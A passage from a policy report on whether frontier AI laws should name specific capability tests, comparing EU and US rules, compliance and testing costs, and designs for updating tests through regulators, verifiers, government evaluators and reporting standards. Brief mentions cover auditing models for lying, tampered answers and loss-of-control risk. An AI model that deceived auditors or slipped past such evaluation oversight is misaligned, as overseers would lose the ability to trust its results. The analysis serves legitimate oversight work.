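Companies get this certainty only once the standard is finished. The standards for high-risk AI systems, such as recruitment software, were originally due in April 2025, but the standards bodies missed the deadline. A company preparing for the duties that would have begun in August 2026 could either build its own compliance system and risk having to rebuild it when the standard arrived, or wait and hope for a postponement. The EU postponed the duties, which benefited the companies that had waited.

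Frontier developers have had no such postponement, and they still have no harmonised standard to follow. CSIS describes the Act's duties for them as broadly worded, with the details left to the Code of Practice. Following the Code doesn't give developers the presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard would.

The Code doesn't settle every practical question either. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) argues that the Code requires risk tiers and quantitative indicators but doesn't explain well enough how to turn them into a working system. A developer can therefore follow the Code in good faith and still be unsure whether the AI Office will accept its tests.

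### Fair notice in American law

In the United States, the worry about vague duties has a constitutional basis, because the government may not punish people under a law that fails to give them fair notice of what it forbids or requires. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside findings against two broadcasters because the Federal Communications Commission had tightened its policy on brief swearing and nudity only after the broadcasts. An AI developer could make a similar argument if a regulator decided after a model's release that "adequate" testing had required a laboratory trial.

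New York's original RAISE Act, for example, contained a vague duty. It banned the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" (Future of Privacy Forum, *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2025). Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked why a developer that had passed an independent audit should also have to meet a separate test of reasonableness. One answer is that a company with a poor plan can still pass a compliance audit. But Rinehart was right that a company could pass every check it knew about and still break the law.

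Naming a test would solve only part of this problem. A developer would know that it had to run the Pipette Test, but it wouldn't know whether a score of 28 meant that the risk was reasonable unless the law also set a pass mark.

Courts are also less strict about vagueness in laws that regulate business. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court reasoned that companies can be expected to read the relevant law before they act, and may be able to ask the agency what it means. This reasoning is especially strong for a handful of large companies that deal with regulators all the time. American law also imposes many duties to act reasonably, including in negligence. Fair notice is a good reason for an agency to explain what it expects before it punishes anyone, but it doesn't require the legislature to name a test.

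Careful definitions can give companies much of the notice they need. California's law, in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk partly by the size of the harm, which must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. A company still has to judge whether such a risk is "foreseeable and material", but it knows how large a disaster the law covers.

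### Undefined terms in OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law on 2 June 2026, and Khan's critique followed two weeks later. Under the blueprint, developers would evaluate their models for "severe risks", whistleblowers could report those risks, and developers would remain accountable for "severe harms". Khan objects that the blueprint never defines "severe risk", although all three provisions depend on the idea.

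In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, but four years later, Khan writes, there was still no settled definition of the incidents they had to report. The blueprint's term "critical safety incident" could lead to a similar delay. Khan also points out that the blueprint doesn't say which companies the law would cover or who would pay for compliance, so nobody can tell whether the law would protect start-ups or established companies.

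Named tests couldn't fill all of these gaps, because two of the blueprint's main concerns, loss of control and AI that speeds up its own development, have no accepted measurement. A legislature that insisted on naming tests for them would have to choose doubtful ones or wait. It could act much sooner if it instead defined the harms and required companies to explain their methods.

One part of the blueprint would give developers a great deal of certainty without naming a test. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models within a fixed period before release, and if it missed the deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan objects that the requirement would therefore be weakest when the agency was most overloaded, and suggests either funding CAISI to match its workload or giving it a limited extension when it misses the deadline. An extension of, say, three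 weeks would preserve most of the certainty, because the developer could still plan for the latest possible date.

### What compliance and testing cost

There are few good estimates of what frontier AI laws cost companies. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) examined a draft of the AI Act that was stricter on general-purpose models than the alternatives then under negotiation. It estimated that compliance would cost 0.07% of the investment in a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and 1.34% for one trained with 10<sup>24</sup>. Internal evaluations would cost between €362,500 and €644,042 per model, and external ones between €101,162 and €410,201. Documentation and quality management would add €360,000 whatever the model's size.

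The lower figure for internal evaluations assumes five extra staff for three months at San Francisco salaries. The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules, and it based the calculation on a draft that never became law. Its estimate also assumes that developers run no laboratory trial. But it shows why smaller developers care more about compliance costs, which are about 19 times as high a share of investment for the smallest model as for the largest.

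For AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, Rinehart, who opposed the RAISE Act, asked several language models how long a frontier company would need to comply with the June 2025 version of the bill. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At $200 an hour, the highest first-year estimate comes to $562,000, or about 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million. This is weak evidence because the models had no compliance records to work from, and Rinehart also calls compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable".

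Official figures are less useful. A California Legislature fiscal analysis of SB 53 covers costs to the state, and calls the cost of enforcing the whistleblower rules unknown but potentially significant. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites much higher estimates for the EU, of up to 17% of the cost of an AI system or €400,000 for some types. These estimates are for the AI Act in general. The 17% estimate dates from 2021, before the Act had any rules for general-purpose models, so it is a poor guide to what a frontier developer would pay.

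The cost of running the tests is better documented. The table combines figures from earlier sections with newer ones from Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026).

| Testing | Cost |
|---|---|
| One AISI cyber run with a limit of 50 million tokens | About $10 on average |
| One successful attack on Zero Energy by GPT-6.2 Astra | $168 (median) |
| One run of GAIA, a set of office-assistant tasks, on a frontier model | As much as $2,829 |
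| 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks | About $40,000 |
| Laboratory trial with 153 novices | $1.9 million |

Even if the law names a test, the cost of running it may be hard to predict. Hugging Face describes a comparison of agent setups in which the most expensive cost 33 times as much as the cheapest on identical tasks. If a law named the test but did not specify the agent setup, one company might spend $1,000 and another $33,000 to meet the same requirement.

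For a leading developer, delay is likely to cost more than any of these tests. If a new model would bring in an extra $100 million a month, each week of delay would cost about $23 million, 12 times the cost of the laboratory trial. The developer would gain much more from knowing when a regulator will decide than from saving money on the test.

### Paying for two tests

An outdated named test adds to a company's costs if the company also runs a better one. Suppose a developer trusts a newer biology test, in which the model runs a simulated laboratory, and spends $300,000 on it for each release. Under an open duty, the developer also pays $80,000 for legal advice and documents to justify its choice. If the law names a test, the $80,000 falls to $10,000, but the developer must also pay for the named test. All the figures except the cost of the laboratory trial are invented.

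| Cost per model | Open duty | Pipette Test named | Laboratory trial named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the company trusts | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Test the law requires | – | $50,000 | $1,900,000 |
| Legal advice and justification | $80,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | $380,000 | $360,000 | $2,210,000 |

Naming the Pipette Test saves the company $20,000, even though the test is useless, because the test costs less than the $70,000 the company saves on legal work. Naming an outdated laboratory trial would be a serious waste, because a company with four releases a year would spend $7.6 million on it.

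The bigger danger is that the company stops running the test it trusts. If it ran only the Pipette Test, its costs would fall to $60,000 and it would still comply fully with the law. A responsible company might keep the better test anyway, but the law would no longer give it a reason to.

Staff time can also matter more than money. If the same five specialists need six weeks for the trusted test and two more for the legal one, the company has to delay the release, hire more people or cut the trusted test short. Specialists in biological weapons are hard to hire, so even a rich company may be left with only the delay or the shorter test.

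### When a test is worth its burden

EU law already limits how much testing regulators can demand. Under the principle of proportionality, a measure must be suitable for its purpose and no more burdensome than necessary, and its burden must not clearly outweigh its benefit. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) apply this principle to AI tests in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, a policy article in *Science*. Several of them work at the EU's AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity.

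On their account, a suitable test is realistic, closely tied to the risk, scientifically rigorous and sensitive enough to detect meaningful differences between models. A test is necessary if no less burdensome test is at least as informative. Burden includes money, staff time and intrusion into the company's systems. When regulators balance the burden against the benefit, they should also consider the company's size and whether it caused its own difficulties. A large developer that set itself an impossible release date would therefore have a weak excuse for skipping a test.

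They compare three tests of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws:

- HonestCyberEval points the model to the code that contains the flaw, so it is cheap to run. Failure is informative, but success is only a weak sign of danger.
- BountyBench is closer to the work of security experts and covers more stages of an attack, but takes more effort to set up.
- CyberGym has the largest and most varied set of flaws and appears to cost the most.

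None of the three tests replaces the others, because each can provide a level of information that the other two can't provide as cheaply. A regulator might start with HonestCyberEval and require one of the others if the model did well or other signs suggested a higher risk. This would spare weaker developers most of the expense. The leading companies would probably go straight to the harder tests, since their models do well on easy ones. The approach relies on good elicitation in the first test, since a badly run one like Meta's would end the testing too soon.

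A test fixed in law fits badly with this approach. A saturated Pipette Test would no longer be sensitive, so a regulator would struggle to defend it as suitable. But step-by-step testing gives companies less certainty, because they can't know at the start how many tests they will have to run. A regulator could reduce this uncertainty by publishing in advance which results lead to the next stage. Mougan and colleagues concede that there is no agreed way yet to measure how informative a test is, so the final choice will still involve judgement.

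Auditors may also be able to reduce the burden by substituting one resource for another. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks as auditors and varied their size, the number of queries they could make and their access to a model's internal workings. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access when estimating a model's bias, but access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had tampered with the model's answers.

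If these results carry over to dangerous-capability evaluations, a company reluctant to expose its trade secrets could sometimes offer more queries and computing power instead. That is still uncertain, because the bias and tampering experiments used small classifiers, and the only experiment with large language models was about detecting lies. But the results suggest that a law shouldn't require the same level of access for every audit.

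### Which kinds of certainty need a named test

Most of what a developer needs to know in advance doesn't depend on the choice of test.

| What the developer wants to know | What would settle it | Named test needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the law cover us? | A threshold for computing power or revenue | No |
| Which harms count? | A definition with numbers | No |
| When must we report an incident? | A deadline | No |
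| Who has to review our testing? | A named procedure, such as an annual audit | No |
| When can we release the model? | A deadline for the regulator's decision | No |
| Will the regulator accept our tests? | Advance approval or a safe harbour | No, though a list of accepted tests is one option |
| How do we compare with our rivals? | A common test, run in the same way | Yes |
| Which score would block a release? | A common test and a pass mark | Yes |

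Existing rules provide several of these. California generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU Code sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers. The law names both the procedure (an annual compliance audit) and the revenue above which a company must have one.

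Illinois also has a safe harbour, a provision that treats a company as compliant if it takes a specified step. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that a state agency must list any federal requirements at least roughly as strict as the state's own on incident reporting, risk reduction and audits. A company could then satisfy the state's requirement by meeting the federal one. A safe harbour could also list accepted tests, but companies would then have the same reason to stop at the listed test as under a harmonised standard.

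Comparing companies requires a common test, and the regulator would also have to set the computing budget and other test conditions. The case for naming a test is strongest for such comparisons, since an outdated one does little harm.

A pass mark would give developers the certainty they would probably value most, because they would know before a release that, for example, a score of 29 was legal and 31 was not. It is also the hardest to justify, because a legislature would face the same ambiguous evidence that made Anthropic's biology thresholds hard to apply.

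## Can a law set a firm minimum and still let the tests change?

A legislature can put the duty to test in statute and let a regulator, a licensed verifier, a government tester or a standards body choose and replace the tests. It can also let the developer do this, if the law makes the developer justify its choice to outside experts or report its testing in a set format.

To compare these six designs, suppose officials approve the Pipette Test in January, when leading models score between 20 and 60. Any model that scores above 30 must have basic safeguards against helping with biological weapons. By July, every leading model scores about 95 and has those safeguards. A newer test, in which the model runs a simulated laboratory, could show which models need stronger safeguards. One developer plans a release in September and would rather keep using the Pipette Test, which is cheap and can't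 lead to any new obligations.

### A regulator that must review its tests

An agency could name the test in a regulation that a statute requires it to review on a schedule. If developers had to report their scores, the agency's staff would notice the problem in July. Suppose the agency needs six months to draft a replacement rule, take comments and adopt it. If it started at once, the new test would be in force by January. If it waited for an annual review, the old test would stay in place until the following July. Either way, the September model would come out after a test that revealed almost nothing.

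According to Khan, one reason to keep the slow procedure is that a body that updates its own standards is always open to influence from the companies that know the technology best. Public comments and a duty to give reasons make it harder for those companies to shape the rules unnoticed.

The statute could also shorten the gap by requiring a review as soon as every leading model scored above, say, 90. Or it could impose a general duty to test adequately, in addition to requiring the named test. The developer would then have to explain in September why it had not used the simulated laboratory.

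A regulator can set a firm minimum and still let the tests change only if the legislature gives it the power to write rules. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, compares the Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, with existing state laws. The draft would have let the Commerce Department set the "minimum quality" of developers' frameworks and model reports. Illinois gave no agency explicit power to write rules for its audits, so auditors have only the statute's general wording to follow. Bullock also notes that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a framework that describes its practices cursorily.

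### Licensed verifiers whose methods need approval

The July text of the FRONTIER Act requires approval of each verifier's methods, and a verifier that uses obsolete ones could lose its licence. Under such a system, the verifier would see the July scores directly. If its approved plan explained how to replace a worn-out test, it could switch to the simulated laboratory within weeks and use it on the September model.

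The developer could respond by hiring another verifier whose plan still relied on the Pipette Test. The agency would have to notice and act against that verifier, which could take months if the verifier contested the decision. Meanwhile, the model would go on sale with a licensed body's approval, which could reassure the public more than the company's own unchecked claim.

Changing who hires and pays the verifier would reduce this problem. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) cites a field experiment on pollution audits in India, where factories usually chose and paid their own auditors. When researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund, the auditors reported pollution more truthfully. An AI regulator could similarly assign verifiers and collect their fees from developers.

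A verifier's findings also need legal consequences. Bullock notes that the Great American AI Act would have penalised a developer for failing to hire an auditor or provide records, but might not have required it to act on the auditor's recommendations. A verifier could then run a better test, find a serious problem and have no power to make the developer fix it.

### Government evaluators who test directly

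Khan questions whether the United States needs a private market of verifiers. FedRAMP, the federal programme for checking cloud services, uses private assessors because there are too many services for officials to examine. There are only about five frontier developers, so government staff could do the work. Khan thinks this might be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent, and it would keep the testing close to classified information about weapons.

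Government testers would probably notice the problem first, because they would see every company's scores side by side. They could run the simulated laboratory on the September model even if the developer objected. This might take days or weeks if the test was ready. If they had to build it first, it could take closer to the five months AISI spent on Zero Energy. They would also need legal power to act on the result, because a regulation that still tied safeguards to the Pipette Test would not require stronger ones.

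A review deadline can undermine this design. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the review missed its deadline. Khan warns that models would therefore ship whenever the evaluator was too busy.

Suppose the deadline is four weeks, each evaluation takes one team three weeks, and the agency has two teams. If five developers submit models in the same week, the agency will finish two evaluations in time, and the other three models can go on sale without a completed evaluation. A three-week extension would let the two teams finish four. Five teams could finish all five within the original four weeks. In this case, hiring more testers would help more than extending the deadline, but the extension is cheaper and a legislature could grant it immediately.

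### A standards body or taskforce

In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) proposed that a group of independent researchers write and update standards for evaluating general-purpose AI in the EU. The group would sit within one of two bodies that the AI Act had created, either the scientific panel that advises the AI Office or an advisory forum that includes a European standards organisation. Industry experts could join only if the group sat within the forum.

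The standards would promote four qualities:

- internal validity, meaning that a result is true of the test as run and doesn't come from chance or the wording of a question
- external validity, meaning that the result is a good guide to what the model does outside the test
- reproducibility, meaning that another team gets a consistent result from the same data, code and conditions
- portability, meaning that different organisations can run the evaluation without rebuilding it for their own systems.

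The taskforce would also describe experiments that could demonstrate each risk, approve outside evaluators, and audit evaluations by developers and the AI Office. It would update its standards regularly, for example every 12 months or after an alert from experts.

In the example, the taskforce could learn about the saturated test from its own audits or from an alert. Waiting for the annual update would delay a new standard until January. If an alert came in July and the members agreed quickly, the taskforce might set a new standard before September. The AI Office would still have to enforce the new standard, and until the old one was replaced, the developer could argue that it had followed the official standard.

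Paskov and colleagues recognise that the taskforce might struggle to match industry salaries or might work too slowly because its members have to reach consensus. They also warn that extra procedures could discourage new evaluators and experiments with better methods, and that official standards could make people believe the risks were under control.

They hoped the EU's Code of Practice would commit developers to supporting the taskforce. The finished Code shares several of the proposal's aims but doesn't create the taskforce.

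Frazier (2023), in *The Case for Prioritizing the Creation of an AI Benchmarking Consortium*, proposed a more independent body, modelled on the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. The consortium would keep developing new tests and publish results that regulators and the public could understand. It could be public, private or mixed. To keep it independent, Frazier suggested money from AI insurers, a trust funded by the largest AI companies, or public money from outside the annual budget process.

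A consortium could publish the September model's result on the simulated laboratory soon after release, but it couldn't make the developer respond. The insurance institute can run its crash tests on the same car any driver buys, but a consortium with only a customer's access would have to test the model with its safeguards on. If the model refused to discuss viruses, the test would measure its refusals and wouldn't show what it could do without the safeguards.

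Nobody appears to have built such a consortium on the scale Frazier imagined. In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* called for a similar body to accredit and fund AI evaluators and give them independence. It argued that safety claims still rely entirely on evaluations by companies or by assessors they choose. This is an exaggeration, because AISI has published its own results on leading models, but few other bodies have.

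### What NIST's guidance covers

NIST is the closest thing the United States has to an official standards body for AI tests. Its January draft on benchmarks covers how to choose and run them, and how to analyse and report the results. A related document, AI 800-3, describes statistical models that NIST says often quantify the uncertainty in a score more precisely than current methods.

In August, NIST asked for comments on another draft, AI 200-2. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method that helps organisations build their own assessments and avoid one-size-fits-all tests. The newest draft, SP 2400-801, deals with uplift and is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

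NIST has also begun to test AI models on data that their developers haven't seen. The programme initially covers image analysis in areas such as quantum science (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*). It could show regulators how to run secret tests, but it doesn't yet include one for biological weapons.

The guidance focuses on how to test well and leaves the choice of test to the evaluator, so it goes out of date slowly but would give a regulator limited help in July. The international guidance from NAAIMES has a similar gap. It doesn't cover how to build an evaluation or interpret the results, and it leaves most of the special problems of testing AI agents to other documents. A regulator replacing the Pipette Test would need advice on all three.

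### Making developers justify their assumptions

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart point out that an evaluation supports a claim of safety only if certain assumptions hold, and they list three for existing models. The developer must have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm. The test must be a good proxy, so that a model that fails it could not carry out the dangerous task by another route. The testers must also have drawn out enough of the model's ability.

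In July, every leading model now did well on the Pipette Test, so the developer could not use it to argue that its model needed only basic safeguards. Outside experts could reject that argument before the September release, and the regulator could then stop the release without first changing a rule. Models already released would stay on sale unless the law also required developers to withdraw or review them when an assumption failed.

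Seven more assumptions concern future models. One is that warning signs appear early enough for the developer to stop before a dangerous ability develops. In the example, leading scores rose from at most 60 to about 95 in six months, so a developer that tested only twice a year could have missed the change. Barnett and Thiergart say nobody can yet predict how large the gap between the warning signs and the dangerous ability will be, or whether there will be one.

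They would let developers withhold details that might help an attacker. They also think companies should usually run evaluations whose assumptions the companies can't justify, because the results can still be informative. But they think companies should not use those results to argue that a model is safe.

No frontier AI law has adopted the rule that development should stop when an assumption is poorly justified. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal, which includes published outside reviews, is a milder version of the same idea. The success of either version would depend on who chose the reviewers, because a developer that could pick sympathetic experts would have little difficulty persuading them.

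### Minimum reporting standards

STREAM, the 2025 checklist for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks, specifies the information a reader needs to judge a test, but not which test a developer should run. A law could require developers to complete a checklist like this for every model they release.

In September, readers would see that the model had scored 95. They could compare this with experts' scores and ask why the company had relied on such an easy test. But nobody could make the company run the simulated laboratory, and it could keep using the Pipette Test for years if it was willing to be criticized. The checklist would do more about poor elicitation, because a company that asked each question only once, with no tools, would have to admit it.

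Khan writes that for a reporting duty to work, the law must specify what a report contains, how often companies file one and with whom, and who settles disputes about redactions. Companies should also give the regulator a confidential version with nothing removed.

A reporting standard should last longer than a named test, because readers will still need to know how testers elicited the model's capabilities when the test questions change. But a standard can also become too narrow. STREAM, for example, was designed for benchmarks, so regulators would need to add items for trials with human volunteers and for tests of agents that operate laboratory equipment.

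### Adding an expiry date

An expiry clause could supplement any of these designs by ending a test's approval on a fixed date unless someone renews it. Because the Pipette Test would become saturated after six months, a 12-month approval would leave it out of date for the last six. A six-month approval would end just as the test became saturated, but an agency that needed six months to adopt a replacement would have to start work on it the day the Pipette Test came into force.

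What happens after the expiry date matters more than the date itself. If the old test continues until the agency replaces it, the expiry clause has little effect. If the duty to test lapses, the developer benefits from delay and has a reason to obstruct the new test. If the developer can't release a model until reviewers accept another test, it has a reason to help build one. This last option would be hard on a company that was willing to cooperate when the agency was slow, so the law could let the company use an interim test chosen by the agency.

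Congress has considered an expiry date for a different part of AI law. Bullock reports that the Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws on AI development for only three years. States could then have regulated again unless Congress renewed the restriction, so legislators would have had to revisit the law. An expiry date on a required test would similarly press a regulator to review the test.

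### Staff, money and computing power

All these designs need people who can recognise when a test is no longer useful, and the US government has few of them. CAISI recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* estimates its funding this year at about $15 million, including half of a two-year loan. The British institute also has more than three times as many staff.

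IFP, a think tank, considers $15 million too little for the tasks the government has given the centre. Obernolte proposed raising its funding to $100 million but withdrew the amendment, FedScoop reported, because he thought nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. Khan expects specialists' salaries to limit the centre more than computing power, since testing a model uses far less computing than training one. The centre would also need secure computers for classified work.

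According to NIST's official description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, and compares American and foreign models. In 2026 it assessed the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and, with AISI, Kimi K3. NIST also lists an agreement to support evaluation work at the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government.

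NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* offers federal jobs and guest-researcher positions to bring in more experts. Ho and colleagues recommend temporary appointments for the same reason. They cite the Office of Evaluation Sciences, a federal unit that used visiting experts and completed more than 120 evaluations from 2015. That unit no longer exists, which shows that this way of finding staff depends on the survival of the office that uses it.

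Their study of existing law also shows that evaluation can fall short when legislators require it without paying for it. A federal commission recommended letting agencies spend a small share of their programme budgets on evaluation, but Congress left this out of the Evidence Act of 2018 and told agencies to use existing systems. The Treasury has more than 100,000 staff and fewer than five full-time evaluators. The Department of Homeland Security reported 26 uses of AI that affected people's rights in 2024, but its 2025 evaluation plan covered none of them.

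Ho and colleagues write mainly about how agencies evaluate their own programmes, so the comparison with frontier developers is indirect. But a mandate to review the Pipette Test every year could easily produce little more than a short annual document declaring the test adequate.

### Access to the models

A government tester or verifier would need the September model before release. Paskov and colleagues ask for a version without safeguards, permission to fine-tune it, and information about the training data. To protect trade secrets, testers could work in a secure room at the company or through a connection that doesn't let them copy the model.

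CAISI's agreements with developers are voluntary, so it can't insist on this access. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Rep. Whitesides's office, describes a bill that would require federal evaluations before release to test whether a model can carry out AI research by itself. The bill would also give CAISI a limited right to request more information, including developers' internal figures on how much of this research AI already does and how much of that no human reviews. The bill names the ability to be tested but leaves the test to CAISI, so a new version of the test would not need a new law.

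### Independence and political pressure

Ho and colleagues describe how agencies that set their own targets under a 1993 law on government performance learned to choose ones they could reliably meet. In 2023, the Social Security Administration aimed to process new disability claims in an average of 164 days but took 218. It then set a goal of 215 days for 2025. A developer that chooses its own test and threshold has the same temptation.

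Letting a government body choose the tests creates a different risk, that of political interference. In April 2026, the White House removed CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Transformer reports that people attributed this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter asking two senior officials about reports of the order. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 still appeared in July, so the halt was not complete.

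Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November, officials had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that this would let politics influence the centre's findings. Others thought it might bring the centre more attention and money.

In the example, a government team could find in August that the developer's model needed stronger safeguards, and then receive an order not to publish the finding. The public would then know less than under a simple reporting rule. A statute could reduce this risk by giving the director a fixed term and requiring publication by a set date, with exceptions for dangerous details. Congress is considering a bill that would give the centre a permanent legal basis. Transformer's account suggests this would make the centre harder to abolish, but legal status alone would not prevent pressure on its staff.

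### How far a legislature can delegate the choice

American courts increasingly expect Congress to spell out what an agency may do. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes. Bullock therefore advises Congress to state explicitly that a regulator can act on an auditor's findings. A statute that named biological weapons as a risk and expressly let an agency set and replace the tests would be much easier to defend in court than one that only told the agency to promote safe AI.

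Giving a private body the final decision is riskier. If a statute required developers to follow whatever test a consortium chose in future, a developer could argue that Congress had handed public power to a private organisation. The appliance-testing law avoids this problem by having a government department adopt each new version. EU law also limits the discretionary powers the Commission can give to outside bodies, so it would be legally safer for a taskforce to advise the AI Office and let the Office make the binding decisions.

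The government can do some of this without a new statute by setting conditions on what it buys. Ho and colleagues explain that federal purchasing rules already let agencies test what they buy, and that 2025 guidance requires AI contracts to allow independent evaluation. An agency could refuse to buy the September model unless the developer ran a better test. This works only for companies that want government contracts, and a later administration could withdraw the guidance.

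### How the designs handle outdated and weak tests

The table assumes that the simulated laboratory is ready in July. The times are rough estimates for the example.

| Design | Who can require the new test, and how soon | Outdated tests | Weak tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator with compulsory reviews | The agency, in six to 12 months | Moderate protection, because changing a rule is slow | Strong, if the rule also covers elicitation |
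| Licensed verifiers | The verifier, within weeks | Strong, if the approved plan allows replacement | Moderate, because a developer may choose a lenient verifier |
| Government evaluators | The evaluators, in days or weeks | Strong, if they have enough staff | Strong, unless a deadline lets the model ship unexamined |
| Standards body or taskforce | The body by September or January, with a regulator to enforce it | Moderate | Moderate, because the body relies on others for access and enforcement |
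| Declared assumptions | Reviewers and the regulator, before the next release | Strong | Strong, if the developer doesn't choose the reviewers |
| Reporting standard | Nobody | Weak, because readers can only criticise | Moderate, because poor elicitation becomes visible |

Several of the designs work better together. A reporting standard would give the regulator, the verifiers and outside experts the scores they need to see that the Pipette Test had failed, although it can't replace the test. Government evaluators could check a few models each year to find out whether private verifiers were too lenient.

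The best combination also depends on how much testing the government is able to do. A well-funded institute could do most of it. An agency with two teams and a strict deadline would leave some models untested while appearing to have a system for checking them. Until it hired more people, it would do better to require full reports and make each developer justify its assumptions before a release, because a missing or unconvincing answer would at least be obvious.
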